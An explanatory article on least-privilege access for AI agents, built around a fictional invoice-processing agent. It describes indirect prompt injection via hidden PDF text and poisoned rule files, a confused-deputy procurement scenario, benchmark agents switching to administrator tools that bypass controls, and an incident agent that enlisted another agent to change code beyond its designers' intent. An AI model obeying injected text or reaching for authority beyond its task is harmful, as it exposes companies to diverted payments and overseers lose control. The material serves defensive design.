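# Least-Privilege Permissions for AI Agents in Business Workflows: The Invoice-Processing Agent

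## The invoice workflow and the agent that works in it

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. An agent in a business process needs access to some of the company's systems and data, and any of that access can lead to damage if the model makes a mistake or someone manipulates it. Security engineers have long limited this kind of damage by people and ordinary programs through least privilege, the rule that each should have only the access its job requires. The rule is harder to apply to an agent because the agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might try.

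Invoice processing, the handling of suppliers' bills, illustrates the difficulty well. Most of the work is dull reading and comparing, which language models do well. But the process ends in payments, and outsiders write much of the input.

### One invoice, from mailbox to payment

The example in this section is a fictional company, and all its figures are illustrative. It receives 2,000 invoices a month, or 100 per working day, from 600 suppliers. Of these invoices, 1,200 are under $1,000 and average $300, for a total of $360,000 a month. Invoices arrive in a shared mailbox. Nearly everything else happens in the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the company's central software for purchasing, stock and accounts. The ERP system also holds the supplier master file, the company's own record of its suppliers, including their verified bank accounts.

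Suppose a stationery supplier bills the company for 40 cases of paper at $21 a case, $840 in all (again an illustrative figure). Without an agent, the invoice travels like this:

1. **Arrival.** The invoice comes in as a PDF attached to an email. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that handles suppliers' bills, opens the shared mailbox and decides whether the message really is a new invoice. It could be a reminder, or a second copy of a bill the company has already paid.
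2. **Extraction of fields.** The clerk copies the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, the purchase order number, the quantities and the total into the ERP system. The invoice usually prints a bank account too.
3. **Three-way match.** The clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, both of which sit in the ERP system. The order shows 40 cases at $21 and the warehouse counted 40 cases, so the three agree. Had the warehouse counted 36, the invoice would ask for $84 too much, and the buyer who placed the order would decide whether to dispute the bill or wait for the missing cases.
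4. **Account coding.** The clerk assigns the cost to an account in the ledger and to a department: office supplies, say, for the sales team.
5. **Approval.** The manager whose budget bears the cost confirms it in the ERP system.
6. **Posting.** The clerk enters the approved invoice in the ledger. From then on the books show a debt of $840, though no money has moved.
7. **Payment run.** Once a week the ERP system gathers the invoices that have fallen due, takes each supplier's bank account from the master file and builds a list of payments. An employee in finance reviews the list and releases it to the bank.

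Changes to a supplier's bank details happen outside this sequence. When a supplier moves to a new bank, it tells the company, and an employee who maintains the master file checks the request and edits the record. This may happen only a few times a month, but one bad edit misdirects every later payment to that supplier.

### False invoices and changed bank details

Criminals attacked this workflow long before language models could read invoices. The cruder method is to send a bill for something nobody ordered. The three-way match is a decent defence against that because the clerk will find no purchase order, but some bills, such as those for electricity or legal fees, never have one. The other method is to redirect the payment for a genuine bill.

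The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, a public notice with figures up to the end of 2016, describes a fraud known as the "Bogus Invoice Scheme" or "Supplier Swindle". A business receives a request, by email, fax or telephone, to pay a long-standing supplier's invoice into a different account. The request closely resembles a genuine one because the fraudsters first study their target and learn who handles transfers and by what procedure. Some fraudsters also changed the supplier's payment details, so that all later invoice payments went to them.

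The FBI counts these cases as business email compromise, which covers scams in which criminals use hijacked or imitated email accounts, and sometimes phone calls or virtual meetings, to bring about an unauthorised transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud caused larger reported losses. Losses from business email compromise have been fairly steady, at $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024.

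These totals measure invoice fraud imperfectly. They also include home buyers who wire the purchase price to an impostor, and they cover only what victims chose to report. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), which also uses police data and bank filings, counts 305,033 incidents and $55.5 billion in "exposed" losses worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023.

Only 135 of the 2025 complaints about this fraud mentioned artificial intelligence, with losses of about $30 million, or 1% of the total. These complaints concern criminals who use chatbots to write convincing emails or software to clone an executive's voice, not attacks on a company's own agent. Victims often cannot tell whether AI played a part, so the true share is probably higher, but the fraud plainly works without AI.

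A defrauded company may not get its money back. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion stolen in 3,900 incidents of various kinds of fraud, and it froze 58% of that money. These figures cover only cases in which someone noticed and reported the transfer soon enough for a freeze to be worth trying.

Evaldas Rimasauskas used this method to steal more than $120 million from two American internet companies. According to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019), he registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian maker of computer hardware and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. The two American companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with the real manufacturer. Between about 2013 and 2015, their employees received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer's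 staff and directed them to pay what they owed into the new accounts. After the companies wired the money, Rimasauskas moved it through banks in several countries and had forged invoices, contracts and letters submitted to banks to explain the large transfers. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. The prosecutors did not name the companies, but Bloomberg identified them as Facebook and Google (*Scammer Gets Five Years for $120 Million Theft From Facebook and Google*).

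According to prosecutors, Google and Facebook owed the manufacturer money for legitimate goods and services. A three-way match, which tests whether a company owes the amount billed, would therefore probably have found nothing wrong. To catch the false bank account, someone has to compare the requested account with a verified one on file, and this only helps if a colleague has not already changed the file because of the same email.

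### What the agent consists of and what it does

In the company's base design, the agent takes over the reading and comparing and stops once it has produced a draft. People still make the decisions that follow, with one person approving the invoice and another releasing the payment.

| Step | System | Who acts in the base design |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Shared mailbox | Agent reads the email and its attachment |
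| Extraction of fields | Shared mailbox, ERP system | Agent |
| Three-way match | ERP system (orders, goods received) | Agent compares; the buyer settles any difference |
| Account coding | ERP system (list of accounts) | Agent proposes a code in a draft entry |
| Approval | ERP system | Budget manager |
| Posting | ERP system (ledger) | Clerk, working from the agent's draft |
| Payment run | ERP system, bank | Finance employee |
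| Change of bank details | Supplier master file | Employee who maintains the file |

An agent has several parts. The language model interprets the invoice and chooses the next action, but on its own it only produces text. OpenAI's guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), describes the harness as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and working environment. A tool is a defined operation the agent can call, such as "read purchase order". Credentials are the keys or tokens that identify the caller to the mailbox and the ERP system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, also includes external data sources, memory and planning workflows, and treats an agent's privileges as one of its key attributes.

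To process the $840 invoice, the harness first passes the model its standing instructions and the text of the email and the PDF. The model outputs a request to call "read purchase order" with the order number printed on the invoice. The harness makes the call, using a credential that the ERP system accepts, and adds the result to the model's input. A second call fetches the record of goods received. The model compares the three documents, selects an account code and calls a tool that creates a draft entry, and the run ends.

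So the model can act in the ERP system only through a tool and a credential. The company chooses both, which lets it limit what the model does, but it has to set those limits itself. OpenAI points out that a harness does not isolate anything by default, and that a valid credential can give an agent access to a system without specifying which actions the company has authorised there.

Companies could also automate much of this with conventional invoice software, which follows rules its developers wrote. Such a program might read the total from a known position on the page, compare it with the order and accept a difference of up to 1%. When an invoice falls outside the rules, the program stops. It is easy to test because it does the same thing every time. But a company with 600 suppliers gets many invoices with unfamiliar layouts and many emails explaining, for example, that four cases will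 follow next week, and the program handles both badly.

An agent can handle such cases because it can interpret them and adapt, but the same ability can also lead it to exceed its authority. In an example from OpenAI that involves no attack, an invoice agent discovers that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask somebody. Conventional software would stop because no rule covers the renewal. The agent may infer that renewing helps invoice processing continue, and try to pay. Even if the supplier and the amount were both within the agent's limits, the company would not have authorised anyone to sign a contract.

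There is a fair case for not using an agent here. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If most of a company's bills came from a few suppliers in a fixed format, conventional software would probably be the better choice. For the fictional company, the answer depends on where the agent's work stops. Drafting an entry that a person then checks looks fairly low risk, but releasing payments does not. The work is harder to describe as non-sensitive, because even an agent that only reads invoices and purchase orders has access to prices and bank accounts.

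### Strangers write part of what the agent reads

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text the agent reads to make it act for the attacker. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, trace the problem to the lack of a clear boundary between the company's instructions and outside material in the context window, the text the model works from. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the agent's input. In an indirect injection, the instructions are inside a web page or document, such as an invoice, that the agent opens while working.

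A forged invoice might include white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and the finance director has confirmed the new account, with instructions to update the record and mark the bill as urgent. A clerk looking at the page wouldn't see this text, but software that extracts text from the PDF can pass it to the model along with the quantities and prices.

Neelou and colleagues argue that design changes cannot fully eliminate attacks of this kind. They review existing defences, including keyword filters, separate detection models and special training, and conclude that these offer no security guarantees. They are promoting their own defence, which gives them some reason to be hard on the others. But their defence also relies partly on the model's own reasoning to reject malicious text, so it does not obviously escape the problem they describe.

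The invoice workflow is unusually open to this attack because the company gives the mailbox address to anyone who might bill it, so an attacker can send the agent a message without breaking into anything. The company cannot close the mailbox to outsiders without cutting off its suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate says criminals could put malicious prompts in phishing messages to make an agent that monitors a mailbox download harmful software. Accepting mail only from known suppliers would block some of these messages, but not those from a criminal who has taken over a real supplier's email account, which is a common way to commit the older fraud too.

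In the base design, the agent cannot carry out the hidden instruction about the new bank account, because none of its tools edits the supplier master file or releases a payment. The injected text could still corrupt the draft. For instance, it could lead the model to add a false note that someone has verified the new account by telephone, which the attacker hopes will convince the employee who maintains the master file. This would be the supplier swindle again, carried out through the company's own agent, and it would succeed only if a person acted on the note without checking.

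The same kind of manipulation does much more damage when the agent has more access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that lets an agent manage procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent exercise its access on the attacker's behalf (security engineers call such a program a confused deputy). The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

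## What least privilege means and why it applies to agents

The company in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario broke a rule that dates from 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about computers that many people shared. In 1974, Saltzer had drawn five design principles from Multics, an early shared system, and their 1975 tutorial listed eight, including least privilege. Nobody knew how to build a shared system without flaws, so they offered the principles as a way to make flaws rarer and less serious. In one of their examples, an airline booking clerk can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may not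 want him to print the full passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the request then has to go to a manager.

The principle was originally meant mainly to guard against accidents and errors, and secondarily against deliberate misuse. It was also meant to make investigations easier. If only two programs can edit the supplier master file and a bank account in it changes without explanation, investigators have two programs to examine.

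Saltzer and Schroeder paired least privilege with fail-safe defaults, the principle that a program starts with no access and its designers must justify each addition. They preferred this approach because people notice its mistakes sooner. If the invoice company forgets to give its agent the record of goods received, the agent can't complete a three-way match, and somebody notices on the first morning. If the company instead starts from full access and forgets to block the screen for bank details, every invoice still goes through normally and the gap may stay open for years.

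The American standards institute NIST includes least privilege as control AC-6 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, organisations should allow users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". An agent is a process acting on behalf of users, so the control already covers it. The word "assigned" also rules out the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, even if it might have helped the invoice work.

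A company can't tell from either wording exactly what to grant. Saltzer and Schroeder said their principles work best as warnings. If a design breaks one, the designers should review it and either deal with the problem or confirm that it doesn't matter.

### Permission and authority

To apply the principle, a company has to know what access its agent already has, and a list of permissions can badly understate that access. A permission means that a system will accept a particular operation on a resource from the agent, such as reading a purchase order. The agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through people, programs and other agents.

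Suppose the fictional company gives its agent no way to make payments but lets it edit the supplier master file, so that clerks don't have to retype suppliers' frequent address changes. A forged email with hidden text then leads the agent to replace the stationery supplier's bank account with an attacker's. The next day, a genuine invoice for $840 arrives. The three-way match succeeds because the warehouse received 40 cases of paper. The manager approves the cost and the clerk posts the entry. In the weekly payment run, the ERP system takes the account number from the master file. The finance employee sees the right supplier and the right amount, so she releases the payment, which goes to the attacker's account.

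The agent never had permission to pay anyone, but it had the authority to decide who got the money. If it can edit all 600 suppliers' records, this authority extends to every payment the company makes, including the $360,000 a month for invoices under $1,000 (all the company's figures are illustrative). The fraud could still fail if the finance employee notices the new account number, but authority means what the agent is able to cause, including outcomes that depend on other people being careless.

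Saltzer and Schroeder described how to trace this kind of indirect access. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. For payments, the same method means checking whether the agent has a payment tool, whether it can edit the data that the payment run uses, and whether it can change its own role in the ERP system.

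The fourth question, for an agent that writes fluent English, is whether it can persuade a person or another agent to do any of these things for it. In the base design, the answers to the first three questions are no, but an employee might still act on a false note in a draft. So even in a cautious design, the agent's authority is somewhat larger than its permissions, and how much larger depends on how employees treat its drafts.

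### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agent deployments. An agent's reach is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to it. Its blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced limits in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

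For the fictional company, they come out roughly like this:

| Measure | Base design | Base design plus editing of the supplier master file |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Reads the mailbox, purchase orders and records of goods received; writes draft entries | The same, and also writes to 600 suppliers' records |
| Maximum completed effect | A false draft | A false bank account on file, and possibly a diverted payment |
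| Blast radius | False drafts that the clerk and the manager both miss; misuse of prices and other data the agent has read | The same, and also payments to the wrong account until somebody notices |

The table entry is "possibly" because the outcome depends on what the finance employee checks. If she compares account numbers with a verified record, she makes an independent decision about the account, and the agent can complete only the false edit. If she checks only names and amounts, the agent makes the last decision about the account, so the diverted payment counts as the agent's effect even though a person approved it.

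An agent can also have broad access even when its actions have little effect. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another channel the company permits. The invoice agent has the same problem on a smaller scale because it reads purchase prices to match invoices.

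### Excessive agency and least agency

Two newer terms overlap with least privilege. The first is excessive agency, a term from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets an application do damage when a language model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

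OWASP's example shows how these causes differ. A personal assistant has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming messages, but the developer chose a ready-made plugin that can also send mail. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this with a plugin that only reads mail, which would have removed the excess functionality. A read-only credential for the mail service would have removed the excess permission, because the service would reject any attempt by the plugin to send mail. The developer could also have kept the sending function but required the user to press "send" on each message, which would have removed the excess autonomy.

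Least privilege clearly covers an agent's functionality and permissions, but it covers autonomy less fully. If the invoice agent's job includes writing to suppliers about missing cases, least privilege allows it to send email because the job requires it. The company might still want a clerk to read each message before it goes out.

The other term, least agency, covers this last point. In the guide *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy head of information security at the AI company Anthropic, defines it as granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task". This is nearly the 1975 wording, with "capability" in place of "privileges". The difference matters mainly for actions that an agent needs to prepare but not finish. Clinton's example is an agent that handles email and also reads web search results, which outsiders can write. He recommends that by default it create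 drafts and send nothing to outsiders without human review. The invoice agent's base design follows the same idea.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The magazine attributes the rise to practitioners' view of the threat, so the ranking is better evidence of what worries practitioners than of how often companies lose money because of excessive agency.

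### The argument for removing access

The case for least privilege in an agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent will sometimes make a mistake or do what an attacker wants.
2. The harm it can then cause extends no further than its authority.
3. Access that the task does not need adds to this possible harm and contributes nothing to the work.
4. The company should therefore remove that access.

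*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the parts of a computer that security normally relies on, such as a processor feature that always blocks code from running in certain areas of memory. A model offers no such guarantee. If it correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. If someone sends the company's mailbox 100 malicious invoices, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance will be higher if the attacker learns from failures and lower if the attacker's address gets blocked.

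The company would have errors to deal with even without an attack. An agent that handled 99.9% of 2,000 monthly invoices correctly would still get about two wrong (these figures are again illustrative).

The second premise is close to true by definition, because authority includes indirect effects. But it only helps the company if the limits on the agent hold whatever the model outputs, and if the company has traced the agent's authority correctly. A company that assumed an agent without a payment tool could not influence payments would have underestimated that authority.

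Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Let N be the access that the task needs and A the larger access that the company has granted. Let p be the probability that the agent goes badly wrong in a given month, and let H(N) and H(A) be the average harm when it does, under each level of access. If the premise is true, the extra access adds nothing to the benefit of the agent's work, and removing it saves an average of p × (H(A) − H(N)) a month. This saving can be tiny, but it cannot be negative as long as the extra access never reduces harm. If the ability to edit bank details adds $20,000 to the average harm in a bad month, removing it saves an average of $200 a month when p is 1% and $20 when p is 0.1%.

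A sceptic can reply that extra access is rarely useless, because it is hard to know in advance what an unusual invoice will require, and tight limits can slow employees down. Both problems are real, and where they arise, the company has to weigh the benefit of the extra access against its risk. The algebra above applies only to access with no use, which is common enough when companies grant broad roles for convenience.

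The argument also doesn't address the access the agent keeps. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) notes that traditional access controls don't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

### Will better models make the limits unnecessary?

Clinton reports that models are getting "meaningfully better" at resisting prompt injection and that attackers succeed less and less often, though still sometimes. He works for a company that sells these models, but the claim is plausible. In the algebra above, a lower p makes unnecessary access less risky, but it doesn't give the company a reason to keep that access.

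A second difficulty is that a better model can find new uses for the access it has. Clinton describes this happening with an agent that Anthropic built to help with security incidents. When something breaks at 2 a.m., engineers have to open a chat channel, gather the right people and keep records while they look for the cause. Anthropic gave the agent three tools. It could read production logs, which contained no personal data, use Slack to open the channel and run the process, and draft a document for the review afterwards.

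Before approving the agent, Clinton's team asked what untrusted content it would read, what it could do, how much harm could result and whether anyone could see its actions. They found that it would read only internal logs and messages. It could write new documents and Slack messages, but it couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome they could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel.

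In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and left everything else, including its tools, permissions and prompts, unchanged. Soon afterwards, during an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault in an error report before the responsible engineer arrived. It had done what its instructions required, but it then worked out that it could try to get the fault fixed and sent a Slack message to another internal agent that could change code. The second agent wrote a fix and submitted it for review, and a person checked it before it went into production.

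The incident agent still had no permission to change code. But it could post messages in Slack, where a coding agent accepted requests, so the incident agent had always had the authority to get a code change written and submitted. The older model had never used that authority. Clinton's team seems to have missed this path when it worked out the worst case, which is easy to do when the path runs through another agent. Clinton concludes that companies should limit access and actions without relying on what they believe the current model can't do.

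This is one company's account of its own product, and the episode ended well. Clinton says the worst possible result was a code change containing a log line, and Anthropic has since made this kind of cooperation between agents a regular part of its incident work. Nobody had attacked the agent, so the episode is not direct evidence about prompt injection. It matters here because resistance to injection would not have prevented it. The agent was pursuing its own company's goal in a way its designers had not considered.

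Something similar could easily happen with invoices. Suppose the agent can message buyers in the company's chat service about missing cases, and a year later another department adds an agent that updates supplier records on request. The invoice agent can now get a supplier's bank account changed by messaging the new agent, even though nobody has changed the invoice agent's permissions. A more capable model is more likely to find this route.

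### Is an instruction to use little access enough?

A company could also leave the agent's access as it is and tell the agent to use no more than it needs. This would be cheap and would keep the extra access available for unusual cases. But it only works if the agent reliably picks the more limited of two tools when either would do.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios in fields such as business, healthcare and databases. In each scenario, the agent receives a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Any of the six can complete the task alone. This matters because choosing a higher-privilege tool is sensible when a lower-privilege one can't do the job. Two language models had to agree that every tool was sufficient, and two human reviewers then checked each scenario, with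 a third to resolve disagreements.

The agent has up to five turns. Its first call to any lower-privilege tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A second call to the same tool works. The higher-privilege tools work immediately. Yang and colleagues counted the cases in which the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all the lower-privilege ones.

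Six of the 11 models tested did so in more than 30% of cases. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small model, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the business scenarios, which cover finance and are the closest to invoice processing, the rates ranged from zero for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B. Most models were especially likely to choose tools that had administrator rights or skipped a validation or approval step.

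In one scenario, a user asks the agent, which runs on the small model Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent calls the ordinary enrolment tool and is told that the service is briefly unavailable and to retry. It immediately switches to an administrator's tool that forces the enrolment through, bypassing the usual constraints. It then tells the user that the enrolment succeeded.

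Errors like this one account for much of the problem, at least in the better models. GPT-5.2 used a higher-privilege tool in 53 of the 544 scenarios. It did so immediately in only 5 of those 53, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A company whose systems rarely fail should therefore see lower rates than those reported, which come from a test where every lower-privilege tool fails at first. But business software does go down, and an agent that bypasses controls mainly when tools fail is still a worry.

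Yang and colleagues then gave three small Qwen3 models a security instruction to prefer tools with minimal privileges, avoid elevated ones unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. The instruction reduced the use of higher-privilege tools, but its effect weakened once the lower-privilege tools had failed. Special training worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for an agent that handles money.

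General safety training did not reliably reduce the use of higher-privilege tools. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and it sharply reduced harmful behaviour in two small models. But the use of higher-privilege tools fell only slightly in one model, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose in the other, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because enrolling a student isn't harmful, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has nothing to refuse.

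All of these scenarios are simulated, with tools Yang and colleagues wrote for the test, and they say the setup does not capture the full complexity of working systems. They also tried the instruction only on small models, so the results don't rule out that a strong model with a clear instruction would almost always choose well. I expect newer models to do better than the ones they tested.

But the benchmark also contains no attackers, which makes it easier than the invoice mailbox. An instruction to use little access is text that can affect the model's behavior, but so is everything else the model reads, including any text a forger has hidden in a PDF. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" for this reason. Its example is a coding agent that finds text in a repository telling it to disable a security test. OpenAI wants the repository's own rules to block that change, so that the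 outcome doesn't depend on which text the agent follows.

In ToolPrivBench, an agent could misuse a higher-privilege tool only because the tool was on its list. Clinton recommends removing such tools, so a company that fears an agent will delete its database should remove the delete action from what the agent can call. He adds that an agent with a browser or a command line might find another way to delete the same data, so the company also has to trace the authority these give the agent.

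If the invoice agent has no tool for overriding a failed match, it can't respond to a fault in the ERP system by overriding the match. It can retry, and if the system stays down it can leave the invoice for a clerk. The company pays its suppliers once a week, so a delay of a few hours would usually do no harm.

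## The task as the measure of what is needed

A company can safely take a tool away from its agent only if the agent's work doesn't depend on it, so someone has to define the work first. The minimum set of permissions depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of agent skills, which are add-on packages for agents, describes a skill that collects details about the user's computer and sends a report to a preset address. Both actions are part of the task if the user asked for a report with those details, but they are excessive if the user only wanted an analysis of some code.

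Companies rarely fit an employee's access to a task this closely. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for one set of permissions per role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work, provided the text is exact.

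### A task statement for the invoice agent

"Process incoming invoices" is too vague, because it could include paying them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" gives only a goal, and the model infers which operations the goal requires. The review describes a stricter alternative, an "authorization envelope", which explicitly limits the operations, objects, recipients and time allowed for a task, and how far the agent can delegate it.

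A company can write most of this in ordinary language if it fixes where the task starts, where it ends, and which results it permits and excludes. For the fictional company's agent, the statement could be:

- Start: a new message arrives in the invoice mailbox.
- End: the agent saves one draft entry, or it stops and gives a reason, and the harness puts the message in a clerk's queue.
- Permitted results: a draft entry with the invoice's details, a proposed account code and any differences between the invoice, the purchase order and the goods received.
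- Excluded results: everything else. This includes approving, posting or paying an invoice, changing an order or a supplier's record, writing to anyone outside the company, and buying, renewing or signing anything.

Nobody can list every excluded result, so the statement excludes everything it doesn't permit. Its examples of excluded results help employees see when a later suggestion, such as having the agent email suppliers, would change the task.

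The task statement also has to cover bills that don't follow the usual process. Electricity and legal bills have no purchase order, so in this example the agent stops and a clerk takes over. If the company wanted the agent to draft those bills too, the agent would have to look up suppliers by name in the supplier master file, which would increase the minimum access it needs.

### From the workflow to a permission table

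Once the statement is settled, the company can list what each of the agent's steps in the workflow uses. The last column shows the result of the removal test, which is the step that fails when the permission is taken away.

| Workflow step | System | Operation | Records | Fields | Duration | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Shared mailbox | Read | The new message | Sender, date, text, attachment | One run | The agent has no invoice to work on |
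| Three-way match | ERP system | Read | The purchase order named on the invoice | Supplier, items, quantities, prices, department | One run | The agent can't check prices or ordered quantities |
| Three-way match | ERP system | Read | Goods received for that order | Items, quantities, dates | One run | The agent can't tell whether the goods arrived |
| Account coding | ERP system | Read | List of accounts | Numbers, descriptions | One run | The agent has to guess the code |
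| Draft | ERP system | Create | One draft entry | Invoice details, account code, differences found | One use | The clerk gets no draft |

The table has no row for extracting the fields because the model already has the invoice's text after the first step. It has no rows for approval, posting or payment because people do those steps. The table doesn't limit the agent until the mailbox and the ERP system enforce it.

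Sending email is one of two other permissions that look just as reasonable but fail the test, because the agent can complete every step without it. The agent could use email to ask a supplier about a discrepancy, such as an invoice that charges for 40 cases of paper when the warehouse counted 36. Without email, the agent notes the difference in the draft, and the buyer, who has to settle it anyway, contacts the supplier. With email, hidden text in an invoice could lead the agent to send the company's purchase prices to a stranger.

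The other permission is searching past invoices, which would help the agent spot a second copy of a bill the company has already paid. If the ERP system refuses any draft whose supplier and invoice number match an existing entry, the agent can do its job without the search. Withholding the permission also prevents a manipulated agent from collecting years of prices from 600 suppliers. The search would still have some value, because the ERP system would miss a copy with a mistyped number. A company that wants this benefit can make a separate case for the permission, but the task as stated doesn't need it.

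### Five levels at which to narrow access

A list of tools would cover only part of this table, because the same tool can return one order or all of them. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which least privilege applies to agents. For the $840 paper invoice, they could work like this:

| Level | What the company limits | The paper invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the model can see | Four tools that read and one that creates a draft |
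| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No draft until the agent has read the order and the goods received |
| Argument | The record, recipient or amount in the call | One open order, with the number printed on the invoice |
| Data | How much the tool returns | Quantities and prices, but not the buyer's notes on negotiations |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that reads PDFs gets no access to the ERP system |

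Companies can easily overlook delegation. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request, but not the read-only limit, to a finance sub-agent. The sub-agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can identify its caller but can't trace the request back to a stranger's email.

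### Three ways to find the minimum

The permission table came from analysing the process. Analysis takes little effort and can be done before the agent has run, but its accuracy depends on how well the analyst knows the work, and clerks often do things that no procedure mentions. Having a language model do the analysis doesn't obviously help. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites AuthBench, a test in which leading models had to work out the access a task requires. The models withheld some access that the tasks needed and granted some that the tasks didn't need.

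A company can instead give the agent generous access, log what it uses and remove the rest. There is usually plenty to remove. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which people and programs used only 1% of their permissions. But the agent may also use access it doesn't need. If it searches past invoices every morning just because it can, the search will look essential in the log. Logs can also miss access that the agent needs only once a year, and a new agent has no logs.

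The third way is to take a permission away and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which read files of project rules that an attacker may have altered. In one example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but a rule tells it to upload an archive to another computer first. Aletheia uses a language model to turn the rule into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. It then runs the task once with all three permissions and once without each, always from the same starting state. If the renamed function passes its tests without the connection, the task didn't need the connection, and Aletheia flags the rule as suspicious.

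In the evaluation, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rules and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a rule took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. The method suits coding because programmers already write tests for their code. Shi and colleagues insist that these tests be independent of the rule being checked, since the rule's text could otherwise be used to define the upload as part of the job. For the same reason, the invoice company should judge test drafts against entries its own clerks have checked, and never against anything requested in an invoice.

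Overlapping permissions can distort the results. If the agent can read a whole folder, taking away its permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing, so Aletheia first checks that each removal blocks something. Two permissions can also substitute for each other. Each looks unnecessary while the agent still has the other, but the task fails if both are removed. The company should therefore remove permissions cumulatively and rerun the task after each removal.

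A trial can also miss permissions that are rarely needed. Suppose, for illustration, that one invoice in 200, or ten a month, requires a certain permission. A trial of 50 randomly chosen invoices would have a 78% chance of including none of these (0.995^50). The trial should therefore deliberately include unusual invoices. The company also needs somewhere to send the kinds it still missed, in this case the clerk's queue.

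### PRISM: removal with many tools

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, turned removal into a method for agents with dozens of tools. They define how necessary a tool is for a task as a difference between two probabilities:

necessity = Pr(success with the tool) − Pr(success without the tool)

One of their test agents helps run software systems and has 47 tools. A frequent task is to find a failed release in the logs and file a bug report. The agent succeeds 93% of the time with all its tools but only 5% without the one that reads cloud files, so that tool's necessity is 0.88. Removing the command line makes no measurable difference.

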